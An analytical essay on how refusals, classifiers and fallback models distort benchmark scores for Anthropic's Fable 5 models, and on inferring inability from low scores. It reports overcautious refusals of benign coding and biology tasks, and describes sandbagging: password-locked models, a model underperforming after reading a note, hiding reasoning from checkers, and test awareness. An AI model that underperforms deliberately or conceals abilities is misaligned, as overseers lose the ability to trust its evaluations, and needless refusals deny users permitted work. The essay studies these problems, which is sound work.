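Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same trained weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra classifiers that check requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier language models, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers).

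When a classifier flags a request, the result depends on how the request arrived:

- In Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.
- Through the API, the interface for programmers, the request fails and the programmer gets a reason. Programmers can turn on fallback to another model.
- In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically, and the switch appears in the session log but not in the answer.

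*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, explains that testers who used Claude Code had to search those logs to find out which model had done the work. Anthropic made the classifiers broad to launch sooner and planned to make them more precise later.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check files, web search results and the model's stored memory as well as the user's message, and after a switch the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back. An agent can therefore work on a harmless job for an hour, open a data file that triggers a classifier, and be replaced by Opus for the rest of the job.

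### Three scores from one set of runs

A score for Fable 5 may describe any of three systems:

- **The unguarded model:** the model without the classifiers, which is roughly what Mythos 5's partners use.
- **The guarded model:** Fable 5 on its own, with every blocked task counted as a failure.
- **The product:** Fable 5 with fallback, including credit for the other model's answers.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 30 of them. Fable solves 42 of the other 70, and the fallback model solves 15 of the flagged ones. Fable with the classifiers scores 42%, and the product, which includes the fallback model, scores 57%. Nobody has seen Fable try the flagged tasks without the classifiers. It might solve none of them or all 30, so the usual bounds for declined tasks put its unguarded score between 42% and 72%.

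The product's blended score of 57% is a lower bound on what the two models and the classifiers can achieve together, but not on either model's ability alone. If the unguarded model could solve only ten of the flagged tasks, its ability would be 52%. The fallback model never tried the 70 unflagged tasks, and if it could solve 20 of them, its ability would be 35%.

The blended score is a lower bound on the unguarded model's score if that model would do at least as well as its fallback on the flagged tasks. This assumption is often reasonable. R&D World (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallback and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, which is the expected order. But the assumption needs separate evidence, since newer models sometimes fail tasks that older ones can do, and a small set of flagged tasks could contain several of these.

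Sometimes testers publish only a blended score *B* and the share *f* of tasks that involved fallback. Readers can still work out limits for the unguarded model:

*B* − *f* ≤ ability ≤ *B* + *f*

The low end of the range applies if every fallback answer was right and the unguarded model would have got all those tasks wrong, and the high end applies in the opposite case. In the example, the range is 27% to 87%, twice as wide as the range from the guarded score, so publishing the guarded score as well would halve the uncertainty.

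### The June tests

The 38-point difference comes from Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned on fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th.

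Opus 4.8 therefore supplied the right answer to about 37.6% of the questions. The product got another 6.8% wrong, and either model could have given those answers, so the classifiers must have flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test. The 55.56% is a valid but very loose lower bound on the unguarded model's score. Anthropic's own result for the new model was 94%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: Capabilities*. The model's 94th-place ranking is a poor measure of how much science it knows, but a programmer who asks it science questions without fallback will get about that level of performance.

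The same change in scoring hardly affected Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of its tasks touched a flagged topic. A buyer with ordinary office work could ignore that difference, but a biologist who relied on the index would underestimate the effect on biology tasks.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with fallback and gave it 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest score at the time. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions on average, but benchmarks contain more science than most people's conversations. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

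On Humanity's Last Exam, the blended score was 53%, so Fable without its safeguards would have scored between 44% and 62%. At the low end, it could have been slightly behind Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% by itself, but that is unlikely. If Opus got the diverted questions right at its usual rate, it contributed about four of the 53 points, and Fable got about 54% of the questions it answered itself right.

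The most extreme case was ProgramBench, a programming test on which the classifiers blocked all 200 tasks, so the guarded model scored zero. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the product still ranked first because Opus 4.8 handled the tasks instead. The published score therefore describes Opus 4.8 alone, not the model named on the leaderboard. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% on the test, against 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, so the unguarded model could do most of what Fable refused.

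BestHub thinks the classifiers blocked ProgramBench because its tasks resemble reverse engineering, which both students and hackers use to work out how a finished program operates. Yet Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 5 another 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. Testers can't predict a refusal rate from a benchmark's general subject, so they need to measure it.

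### Checking the figures for Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long professional jobs in 55 fields, such as laying out a circuit board or extracting the accounts from a company's annual report. The paper reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% of 152 public tasks, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

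Claude Code automatically falls back to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refuses a task, so the 22.0% is a blended score. According to the evaluators' breakdown in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8, often partway through.

These figures don't quite fit together. If *d* is the share of diverted tasks, the combined score should be:

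22.8% × (1 − *d*) + 17.6% × *d* = 22.0%

Solving for *d* gives about 15%, less than half the reported 35%. If 35% had been diverted, the combined score would have been 21.0%.

Counting whole tasks explains most of the discrepancy. The two pass rates are possible only if the 152 tasks split into 101 untouched tasks with 23 passes and 51 diverted tasks with nine. The diverted share is then 34%, close to the reported figure. This split also fits the other agents' pass rates on the untouched tasks, 23.8% for GPT-5.5 (24 out of 101) and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 (16 out of 101).

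Such a run would have a combined score of 32 out of 152, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% would require 33.4 passes, which is impossible in a single run. Sun and colleagues repeated some of their runs, so the 22.0% is probably an average over several, while the breakdown comes from one. This is an inference from rounded percentages, but it suggests that the 35% is about right and that the 15% comes from combining a multi-run average with a single-run breakdown.

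On this reconstruction, the pass rates support these claims:

| Figure | What it describes | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8% | Fable 5 alone on 101 tasks | Its ability on those tasks only |
| 15.1% (23 of 152) | The guarded model on all tasks | A floor for the unguarded model, with a ceiling of 48.7% |
| 17.6% | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 51 tasks | Neither model |
| 22.0% | The product on all tasks | The product, with that month's safeguards |

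Fable and Opus together passed nine of the 51 diverted tasks, about as many as Opus passed alone. Opus alone passed 24 tasks in the full set (15.8%), and 16 of those were among the 101 untouched tasks, which leaves about eight among the diverted ones. GPT-5.5 passed 12 or 13 of the diverted tasks, so they weren't especially hard for every agent. On the untouched tasks, Fable 5 passed one fewer than GPT-5.5, too small a difference to rank them.

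### Whether to credit the other model's work

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls attempts to measure Fable 5 without Opus's help "pure" evaluations and those that include refusals and fallbacks "practical" ones.

A pure score counts only the successes that Fable 5 achieved alone, so readers know which system did the work. Only those successes can give a lower bound on the capability of its model. Pure scoring also prevents a model from ranking first on a test it refused to take. But testers still have to decide how to score blocked tasks. Counting them as failures can put a strong model in 94th place, and leaving them out means that the classifiers determine which tasks count.

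Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, left refusals out of its averages. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. On the 917 tasks that both completed, Fable averaged 92.9 points and Opus 92.0. If the refusals had earned zero, Fable's average would have been 90.3. Opus would then have led unless it averaged less than about 32 points on those 26 tasks, which seems unlikely given its usual scores. Counting the refusals, which affected fewer than 3% of the tasks, would therefore probably have reversed the ranking. Tessl disclosed the exclusion, so readers could make this correction themselves.

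A practical score measures what most customers get. Anthropic's apps still return an answer to most blocked requests, so scoring those requests as zero would misrepresent the service. Practical scoring also includes the damage when a switch to the fallback model interrupts a long job. Its weakness is that it depends on the fallback model, so Anthropic could raise Fable's practical score by improving Opus without changing Fable.

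Vals AI's choice to publish both scores seems best. It requires little extra testing, because the API records each fallback, and the difference between the scores shows how much the fallback model contributed. Neither score measures the unguarded model, though. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a test without classifiers would describe "a version of Claude Fable 5 the public can't reach". That is a good reason not to advertise such a score, but it matters less to people worried about someone stealing the model.

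Some scores don't exist because the tests were never run. Anthropic required anyone using Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because its private questions could have leaked.

### Safeguards that change after the test

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and re-released it in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. The data company Mercor reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about ten points to 54.8%.

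| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE: debugging from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents: law, banking and consulting | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging. Mercor attributes it to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Results on professional work that had little to do with security didn't change, which fits that explanation, but outside testers can't switch the classifier off to confirm it.

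As long as the weights stayed the same, the model can still do what it did in June, so the June score remains a valid lower bound on the unguarded model's capability despite the lower July score. But the June score no longer describes the product, and a company that bought Fable 5 for debugging because of that score would have been disappointed.

The measured drop was much larger when testers gave no credit for fallback. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes a rerun of a coding test called BridgeBench in which the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8 and scored zero. Because so few tasks reached Fable, the new score mainly measures how often the classifier fired.

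On 6 August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier, first in its own apps and API, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. In the meantime, two testers using the same model on the same day could have encountered different safeguards if they had bought access from different companies.

Blocked requests about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development now fall back to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking still fall back to Opus 4.8. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, get no fallback. The fallback models have their own safeguards, so the second model may also refuse a blocked task. Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, which may be why hacking requests go to the older model. Opus 4.8 also has some cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic found it somewhat more capable than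 Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests with safeguards off, but only comparable with safeguards on.

#### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Vals AI again scored it both with fallback results included and with them counted as failures, using Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 tasks involved fallback, and counting them as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Without safeguards, the model would therefore have scored between 79% and 88%, depending on how many of those 23 tasks it completed.

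SRE Bench gave a much less useful range. Fallback was involved in 195 of its 262 tasks. The scores of 22.90% and 10.69% quoted earlier correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks without fallback, or 42%, while only 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback were solved, or 16%. The classifiers determined which tasks involved fallback, so these rates don't show that Fable 5.1 is more than twice as good as its fallbacks. The unguarded model's score could be anywhere between 11% and 85%.

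Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. That figure can't be compared with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. Fallback near the end of a long task may account for few tokens but still decide whether the task succeeds. The company also listed the older Fable 5 at 62 in September, down from 64.9 in June. The company had replaced some of the index's tests between those dates, so the drop isn't evidence that the safeguards had become stricter.

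LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks 10,552 times and reported that the refusals were far from random. The model almost always refused tasks on pathogens, such as those on how a virus escapes immunity. It often refused to interpret human genetic data, such as how a variant might affect a patient's response to a drug. But it never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write routine analysis code. A score based only on the tasks it answered would mostly measure its performance in the safer parts of biology.

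On one benchmark of 100 therapeutic tasks, Fable 5.1 answered only seven. Even if all seven answers were right, the model's score without safeguards could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. LatchBio found it too difficult to quantify the improvement over Opus 5, because few tasks remained and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty. It instead described individual examples, such as Fable 5.1 applying the right size limit when counting genetic variants. These examples are good evidence that the model can do particular things, but they don't show how often it does them.

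The largest difference LatchBio found between scaffolds was the one mentioned earlier, with refusal rates of 49.3% and 16.8%. Pi led to more refusals than Claude Code on every benchmark, except with Opus 5, which refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks that didn't concern biosecurity. Neither scaffold consistently led to fewer refusals, so testers have to check each combination of model and scaffold.

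On the biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost immediately, probably because a classifier had flagged the question. On the other benchmarks, most came after the agent had started its analysis. In the median case it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a common type of file for data on individual cells. LatchBio suspects that seeing the raw data led to the refusal. If so, a tester who checked only whether the model accepted the opening question would miss most of the refusals outside biosecurity.

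#### Fable 5.2 and other developers' models

Fable 5.2, the current version, has the same general arrangement. Anthropic still warns users to expect frequent fallback on cybersecurity work and doesn't recommend any of the Fable models for professional biology research. A score for Fable 5.2 therefore needs the same details as one for Fable 5: the date, the scaffold, the fallback model and the number of tasks that involved it.

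Other developers also test with safeguards, and some disclose it. LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 4 Argon on Agents' Last Exam as run with "safety filters on". Its entry for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the reasoning effort and sampling settings but no safeguard setting, so readers can't tell whether the two models were tested under the same conditions.

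Leaderboards tend to leave this information out. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks 15 combinations of models and scaffolds, led by Gemini 4 Carbon with a pass rate of 45.9%. It lists effort, runtime and tokens but not refusals or safeguards, and it includes no Fable models. On another Snorkel AI leaderboard, for scientific work, Fable 5.1 scores 40.0% and Opus 5.5 scores 63.3%. Opus 5.5 may well be better at scientific work, or blocked biology tasks may account for much of the difference, and a single score for each model isn't enough to tell which.

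### Limits that users cannot see

The blocks described so far leave a record, but Anthropic originally planned hidden safeguards for requests about building frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. The company expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It disclosed the plan in the system card but left it out of the launch announcement.

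Many AI researchers objected. Anthropic then said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason for each refusal, as Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* reports. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, two days after the launch.

There was a serious argument for keeping the limits secret. People who want to get past a classifier can try many prompts and learn from which ones it blocks. If the model only gets slightly worse instead, they can't easily tell whether an attempt has worked. But honest testers also can't easily tell whether hidden limits have affected their results.

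The earlier agent solved 40 tasks, failed 25 and declined 35. Its ceiling of 75% depends on the failures being real attempts. If a hidden limit spoiled some of them, that ceiling is too low, just as it is when an agent fails on purpose. A tester who doesn't know how many attempts were spoiled can't safely set the ceiling below 100%, but the floor of 40% still holds.

Testers can also count open refusals, look for a pattern and rerun the tasks in another form. If the developer hides a limit, it has in effect built deliberate underperformance into the product. A transcript may then show what looks like a sincere attempt, and testers don't know which tasks to rerun.

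Safeguards that affect a small share of traffic can still lower a benchmark score substantially. Refusals hardly changed Vals AI's overall index but lowered the GPQA score by 38 points, because GPQA concentrated on flagged subjects. A benchmark of AI research ability might likewise consist largely of requests that are rare in ordinary use. Any such scores from Fable 5's first days could be too low, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

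The drop in quality may also be hard to notice. One reader of the essay described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have known without the notice. Another commenter pointed out that visible blocking came with many more false alarms. These inconvenience users, but testers can correct for them if they can count them.

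### Which test fits which claim

A buyer wants to know whether the product will do a particular job, and the best test is to run it in the buyer's own scaffold, on the buyer's own tasks, with the current safeguards. The results should include answers from the fallback model, because the buyer receives them, but the buyer should also consider the cost. In Tessl's tests, Fable 5 cost $1.25 per task and Opus 4.8 cost $0.74, so a buyer whose requests mostly fall back to Opus might do better to buy Opus directly.

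A regulator deciding whether a product is safe to release has to consider people who try to get around its safeguards. Refusals on an ordinary benchmark don't show that these people would fail to get dangerous help, since the person running the benchmark usually accepts the first refusal. Testers inside and outside Anthropic tried to break Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the company concluded that this was extremely difficult but not impossible. The result of such a test depends heavily on the testers' skill and time. The test should also count dangerous help from the fallback model.

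Anyone who has the weights can run the model without classifiers. Anthropic thought that a well-resourced state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it didn't think such states were prioritizing this. Neither the guarded score nor the product score describes the system such a state would be using.

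Removing the classifiers isn't enough to measure the model's capability, because its training also leads it to refuse. Anthropic ran many of its biological weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without this training. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks, although Anthropic didn't think this significantly affected its conclusions. So testers still need to check a helpful-only model's transcripts for declined tasks.

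| Claim | System and conditions | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer: "This product can do our work" | The current product with fallback, in the buyer's scaffold | Credit the fallback's answers, and count tasks that end without an answer as failures |
| A buyer using the API without fallback: "This model can do our work" | The guarded model, in the buyer's scaffold | Count every refusal as a failure |
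| A regulator: "The public can't get dangerous help from this product" | The product with fallback, tested by skilled people trying to get past its safeguards | Retry each refusal, and report how much effort the safeguards withstood |
| A security planner: "A thief with the weights could do at least this much" | The unguarded model without refusal training, with strong tools and a large budget | Remove the cause and rerun the task, then give no credit for any refusals that remain |
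| A security planner: "A thief with the weights could do no more than this" | The same model, with further efforts to improve its performance | Count remaining refusals as possible successes |

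## From a low score to a claim of inability

Safety decisions often require an upper bound on capability. A developer that wants to release a model with lighter safeguards has to argue that the model can't do something, such as do the work of the few specialists who could design a new biological weapon.

### Floors but no ceilings

Barnett and Thiergart hold that tests can't set an upper bound on ability. Their argument runs roughly like this:

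1. A failed test shows that the model failed under the conditions the testers tried.
2. Under other conditions, such as a new scaffold or further training, the model might succeed.
3. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance.
4. Testers therefore can't know how far the model's ability extends beyond what it has shown.

The second premise has good support, including the hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart add that models learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails tests of every component of a dangerous job might learn what it lacks while doing the job, so failing those tests doesn't show that it is safe.

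These premises imply that a failure cannot prove inability. Barnett and Thiergart also conclude that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence of inability, but that conclusion needs a further premise. Testers who don't know whether a better method exists may still have good reason to think it unlikely. How strongly a failure supports a claim of inability depends on how often the same tests would miss an ability that the model had.

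Suppose testers initially think a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and the model then fails every test. If the tests would miss a real ability 60% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls only to 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If they would miss it 5% of the time, the chance falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. A developer could reasonably treat the model as lacking the ability in the second case but not in the first.

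The third premise matters here because nobody knows the miss rate for a new model. Testers can estimate it by running their procedure on models that researchers trained to hide the ability, since those models certainly have it. But if the procedure finds the ability in 19 of 20 such models, the true miss rate could still be about 22% at 95% confidence, which would leave an 18% chance that the new model has the ability. The estimate also assumes that the new model is no harder to unlock than those 20.

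Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Attackers can exploit only the abilities that people manage to bring out of a model, so testers who are better at this than any attacker can set an upper limit on what attackers will achieve. Testers may have advantages, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further, but they lose them if attackers steal the weights or the developer publishes them. Testers also can't easily judge how skilled a hostile government is, since that information is classified. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought no existing evaluation met this standard.

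The exception doesn't extend to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

### Four conditions that strengthen the case

A low score becomes better evidence of inability as testers rule out other explanations for it. Suppose a model solves five of 100 tasks, fails 60 and declines 35. The worst-case ceiling from the earlier proof is 40%. The testers then run a version trained not to refuse. It solves seven tasks, fails 90 and declines three, which lowers the ceiling to 10%.

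That example combines a low rate of declines with a model version trained not to refuse. The low rate narrows the range, whatever the reason for the declines. On dangerous subjects, testing such a version is often the only way to get a low rate, though it adds little on harmless ones. Neither condition shows that the model did its best on the 90 tasks it failed. The extra training may also have changed what the model can do, so testers should compare the two versions on harmless tasks.

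A third condition is that the score has stopped rising with compute, which makes it less likely that the agent failed only because it ran out of budget. This condition often isn't met, because many models are still improving at the largest budgets that testers have tried. A flat curve can also occur because the agent gives up early or because its scaffold can't make use of the extra tokens.

The most informative condition is that fine-tuning on similar tasks adds little. If a few hundred worked examples raise a score only from 7% to 9%, weak prompting, reluctance and a hidden skill all become less likely explanations for the low score. If the same training raises the score to 60%, testers can't tell whether they recovered an ability or taught a new one. The difference hardly matters to a planner worried about theft of the model, because a thief could run the same training.

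Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or at least to a training service, as well as examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has examples of abilities that people lack, such as finding an undiscovered type of security flaw. A null result is therefore much stronger evidence about known methods than about new ones.

The four conditions aren't independent, so their effects shouldn't be multiplied. A single cause, such as a model failing on purpose, can make several of them look satisfied at once. In the earlier calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it from every test in the set. Then the chance that the model has the ability can't fall below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, however good the tests are otherwise.

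### Experiments with hidden abilities

If a model deliberately underperforms, its score is still a lower bound on its ability, but there is no longer reason to think its ability is close to that score. Researchers have planted hidden abilities in models to study how well testers can find them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, the Elicitation Game, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. They used two kinds of password lock, an ordinary one and one designed to be harder to break.

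On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model. The successful prompts included worked examples and a prewritten start to the model's answer, and combining methods generally helped. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not recover the skill. On programming problems, only further training got past the harder lock, and it worked both with demonstrations of the task and with training the model not to refuse. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever testers can do it.

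An agent's work looks more like programming than a multiple-choice test, so for agents the second result is more worrying. A tester with only a chat window could have tried every prompt in the study and wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

The results also explain why failed fine-tuning is such useful evidence of inability. In an earlier study by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a locked skill. But in all these experiments the researchers knew the skill was there and had suitable examples of it, and testers of a new model may lack both that knowledge and the examples.

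Later work has looked for signs of concealment that don't require demonstrations. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model worse. When a prompt told the model to underperform, noise significantly raised its score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill.

They also tested Mistral Large without telling it to underperform. Instead, the model came across a note that gave it a reason to do badly. In two runs, noise raised its score on 30 mathematics problems from 66.6% to 100%. Mahran considers this weaker evidence because it involves only one model. Noise may also destroy a difficult skill as quickly as it disrupts the model's attempt to hide it, so a score that doesn't rise is weak evidence of honesty.

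Reading a model's written reasoning also helps, but less reliably when the model has been told that its reasoning will be read. Li and colleagues (2025) told models to underperform and had a second model check their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the checker missed 2–6% when the models hadn't been told about it and 16–36% when they had.

### What testing from outside can't expose

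Fine-tuning and noise both change the model. Mahran proves that testers who leave the model unchanged and look only at its replies cannot detect some hidden abilities.

The proof describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. Let *P*(*s*) be what an agent perceives when it receives input *s*, and let *E* be the rule that turns what it perceives into a reply. The agent's reply to *s* is *E*(*P*(*s*)). If two inputs look the same to the agent, it must give the same reply to both.

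Now take a strong model B and a weaker model C, where B can tell apart every pair of inputs that C can. What C perceives is then something B can work out from its own perception by ignoring the extra detail. Call that step *h*. B can reply to any input with:

*E*<sub>C</sub>(*h*(*P*<sub>B</sub>(*s*))) = *E*<sub>C</sub>(*P*<sub>C</sub>(*s*))

C gives the same reply. Since the two models answer every input identically, an evaluator can't tell them apart by changing the questions or the marker.

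A model can't fake a distinction it doesn't draw. If it reads every 8 as a 3, it has to give the same answer to a sum that comes to 3 and a sum that comes to 8, so it will get at least one of them wrong. Testers can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they can show that it doesn't only if the model cooperates. Mahran concludes that any safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model was cooperating.

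The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same input always produces the same reply, with any random seed counted as part of the input, and the model carries no memory from one test to the next.
- The strong model can tell apart everything the weak one can.
- It knows how the weak model would reply, can compute those replies and copies them exactly.
- Testers see only replies. They don't train the model, add noise or look at its internal activity.

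The theorem shows that such a copy is possible, not that any real model could or would produce one. It also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. For example, a program that just repeats its input can tell all inputs apart without being able to solve the task.

The theorem's implications for safety are also limited because a model that copied the weaker one on every possible input would never use its hidden ability unless somebody changed it. A concealing model is dangerous in ordinary use only if it behaves differently from the weaker one on some input, which testers might find. But they can't try every input, and the theorem also holds for a copy that is exact only on the inputs they do try. A thief poses a different threat, because a thief can recover the ability by retraining the model.

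Barnett and Thiergart's objection was about effort, since a better scaffold might always turn a failure into a success. Mahran's objection holds no matter how hard testers try to elicit capabilities from an unchanged model, as long as the copy stays exact. Of the four conditions, fine-tuning most clearly avoids this objection. Further training to stop refusals can also avoid it, as the programming results showed.

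The theory also implies that a concealment detector triggered by failure will flag genuinely weak models, since they fail tests too, and may miss a model that imitates a weaker one well. Mahran recommends including genuinely weak models as a control group.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can selectively underperform in tests only if it can tell them from real use. According to the online writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's latest figure for this is 43%, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

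The percentages measure something narrower than they seem to. They come from audits of behaviour, in which Anthropic stages situations to see whether a model misbehaves. An investigating model uses tools that read the audited model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score was 6 or more, which means that the readings connected the model's suspicion of a test to a particular choice it made. A model that suspected a test but seemed to act no differently would score lower. cheema finds the wording of the results confusing and complains that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

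The figures don't show that 43% of capability scores are too low, because they don't concern capability tests and because a model that suspects a test may also try harder. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 describes how a version trained not to refuse recognised the format of a biology test and decided to help partly because it seemed to be a test. Its suspicion probably raised the score.

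Estimates of awareness also depend on how it is measured. In June, Anthropic compared three methods. Two used the model's internal activity, and the third used its answer when asked afterwards how realistic the situation had seemed. Each could distinguish staged transcripts from real ones, but the three were only weakly correlated. All three gave higher readings for more far-fetched scenarios, and some dangerous situations are hard to stage convincingly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models.

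Rising awareness of being tested does weaken one reason for trusting low scores, which is that a model can't underperform only in tests if it never notices them. An experiment would be more informative than a percentage. Anthropic has suppressed internal signals linked to awareness during behaviour audits, and suppressing one of the three it tried clearly increased misbehaviour. Testers could do the same during a capability test and see whether the score went up.

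### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, known as CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but low scores weren't the main reason. On a task that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, for example, the model's average was above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants.

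The strongest piece of evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models to design a defence against a hypothetical plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. There were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the exercise couldn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

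Anthropic put most weight on two weaknesses that human experts had observed. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered genuinely new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. These failures occurred in long, serious attempts, so they are much better evidence of a limit than refusals would be.

Anthropic also argued that models usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model takes expertise in both science and language models. The second argument is weak for this threshold, since a well-resourced team could hire both kinds of expert. Some of the evidence also suggested untapped ability, since the model improved on nearly every measure when Anthropic gave it more time, twice as many tokens and reports on earlier attempts at the RNA task. The company also hadn't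 been able to check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

#### Refusals in the biology tests

Anthropic used the helpful-only version for the expert red-teaming, for the trials that measured how much the model helped people with weapons-related work, and for the automated tests on known weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the crop exercise and the automated tests on novel weapons, because those tasks rarely led to refusals. Anthropic expected the two versions to have similar abilities but didn't compare them directly.

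To look for refusals and deliberate underperformance, the company had an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts. Of these, 1,700 came from the automated tests on known biological weapons, 500 from hacking tasks and 240 from tests of AI research. Researchers read the nine that the grader flagged. In six, the model being tested had considered refusing and then gone ahead. In two, it had decided not to try its hardest at one part of a harmful task, though this may not have made its answers worse. In the last, it had decided not to improve its result by unfair means.

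Nine out of 2,440 is reassuring about open reluctance, but less so about hidden reluctance, because the grader could judge only what appeared in the transcripts. Anthropic says none of these tests was critical to its threshold decisions, so the check bears on the CB-2 judgement only indirectly.

Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic did not treat a low score as proof of inability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below the company's 0.80 threshold for notable ability and Mythos Preview's score of 0.81. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that left out steps worth marks under the marking guide, and it continued to treat the model as able to help with known weapons.

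#### Later judgements

In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This reasoning is sound if the earlier judgement was right, but it carries over the uncertainty in that judgement.

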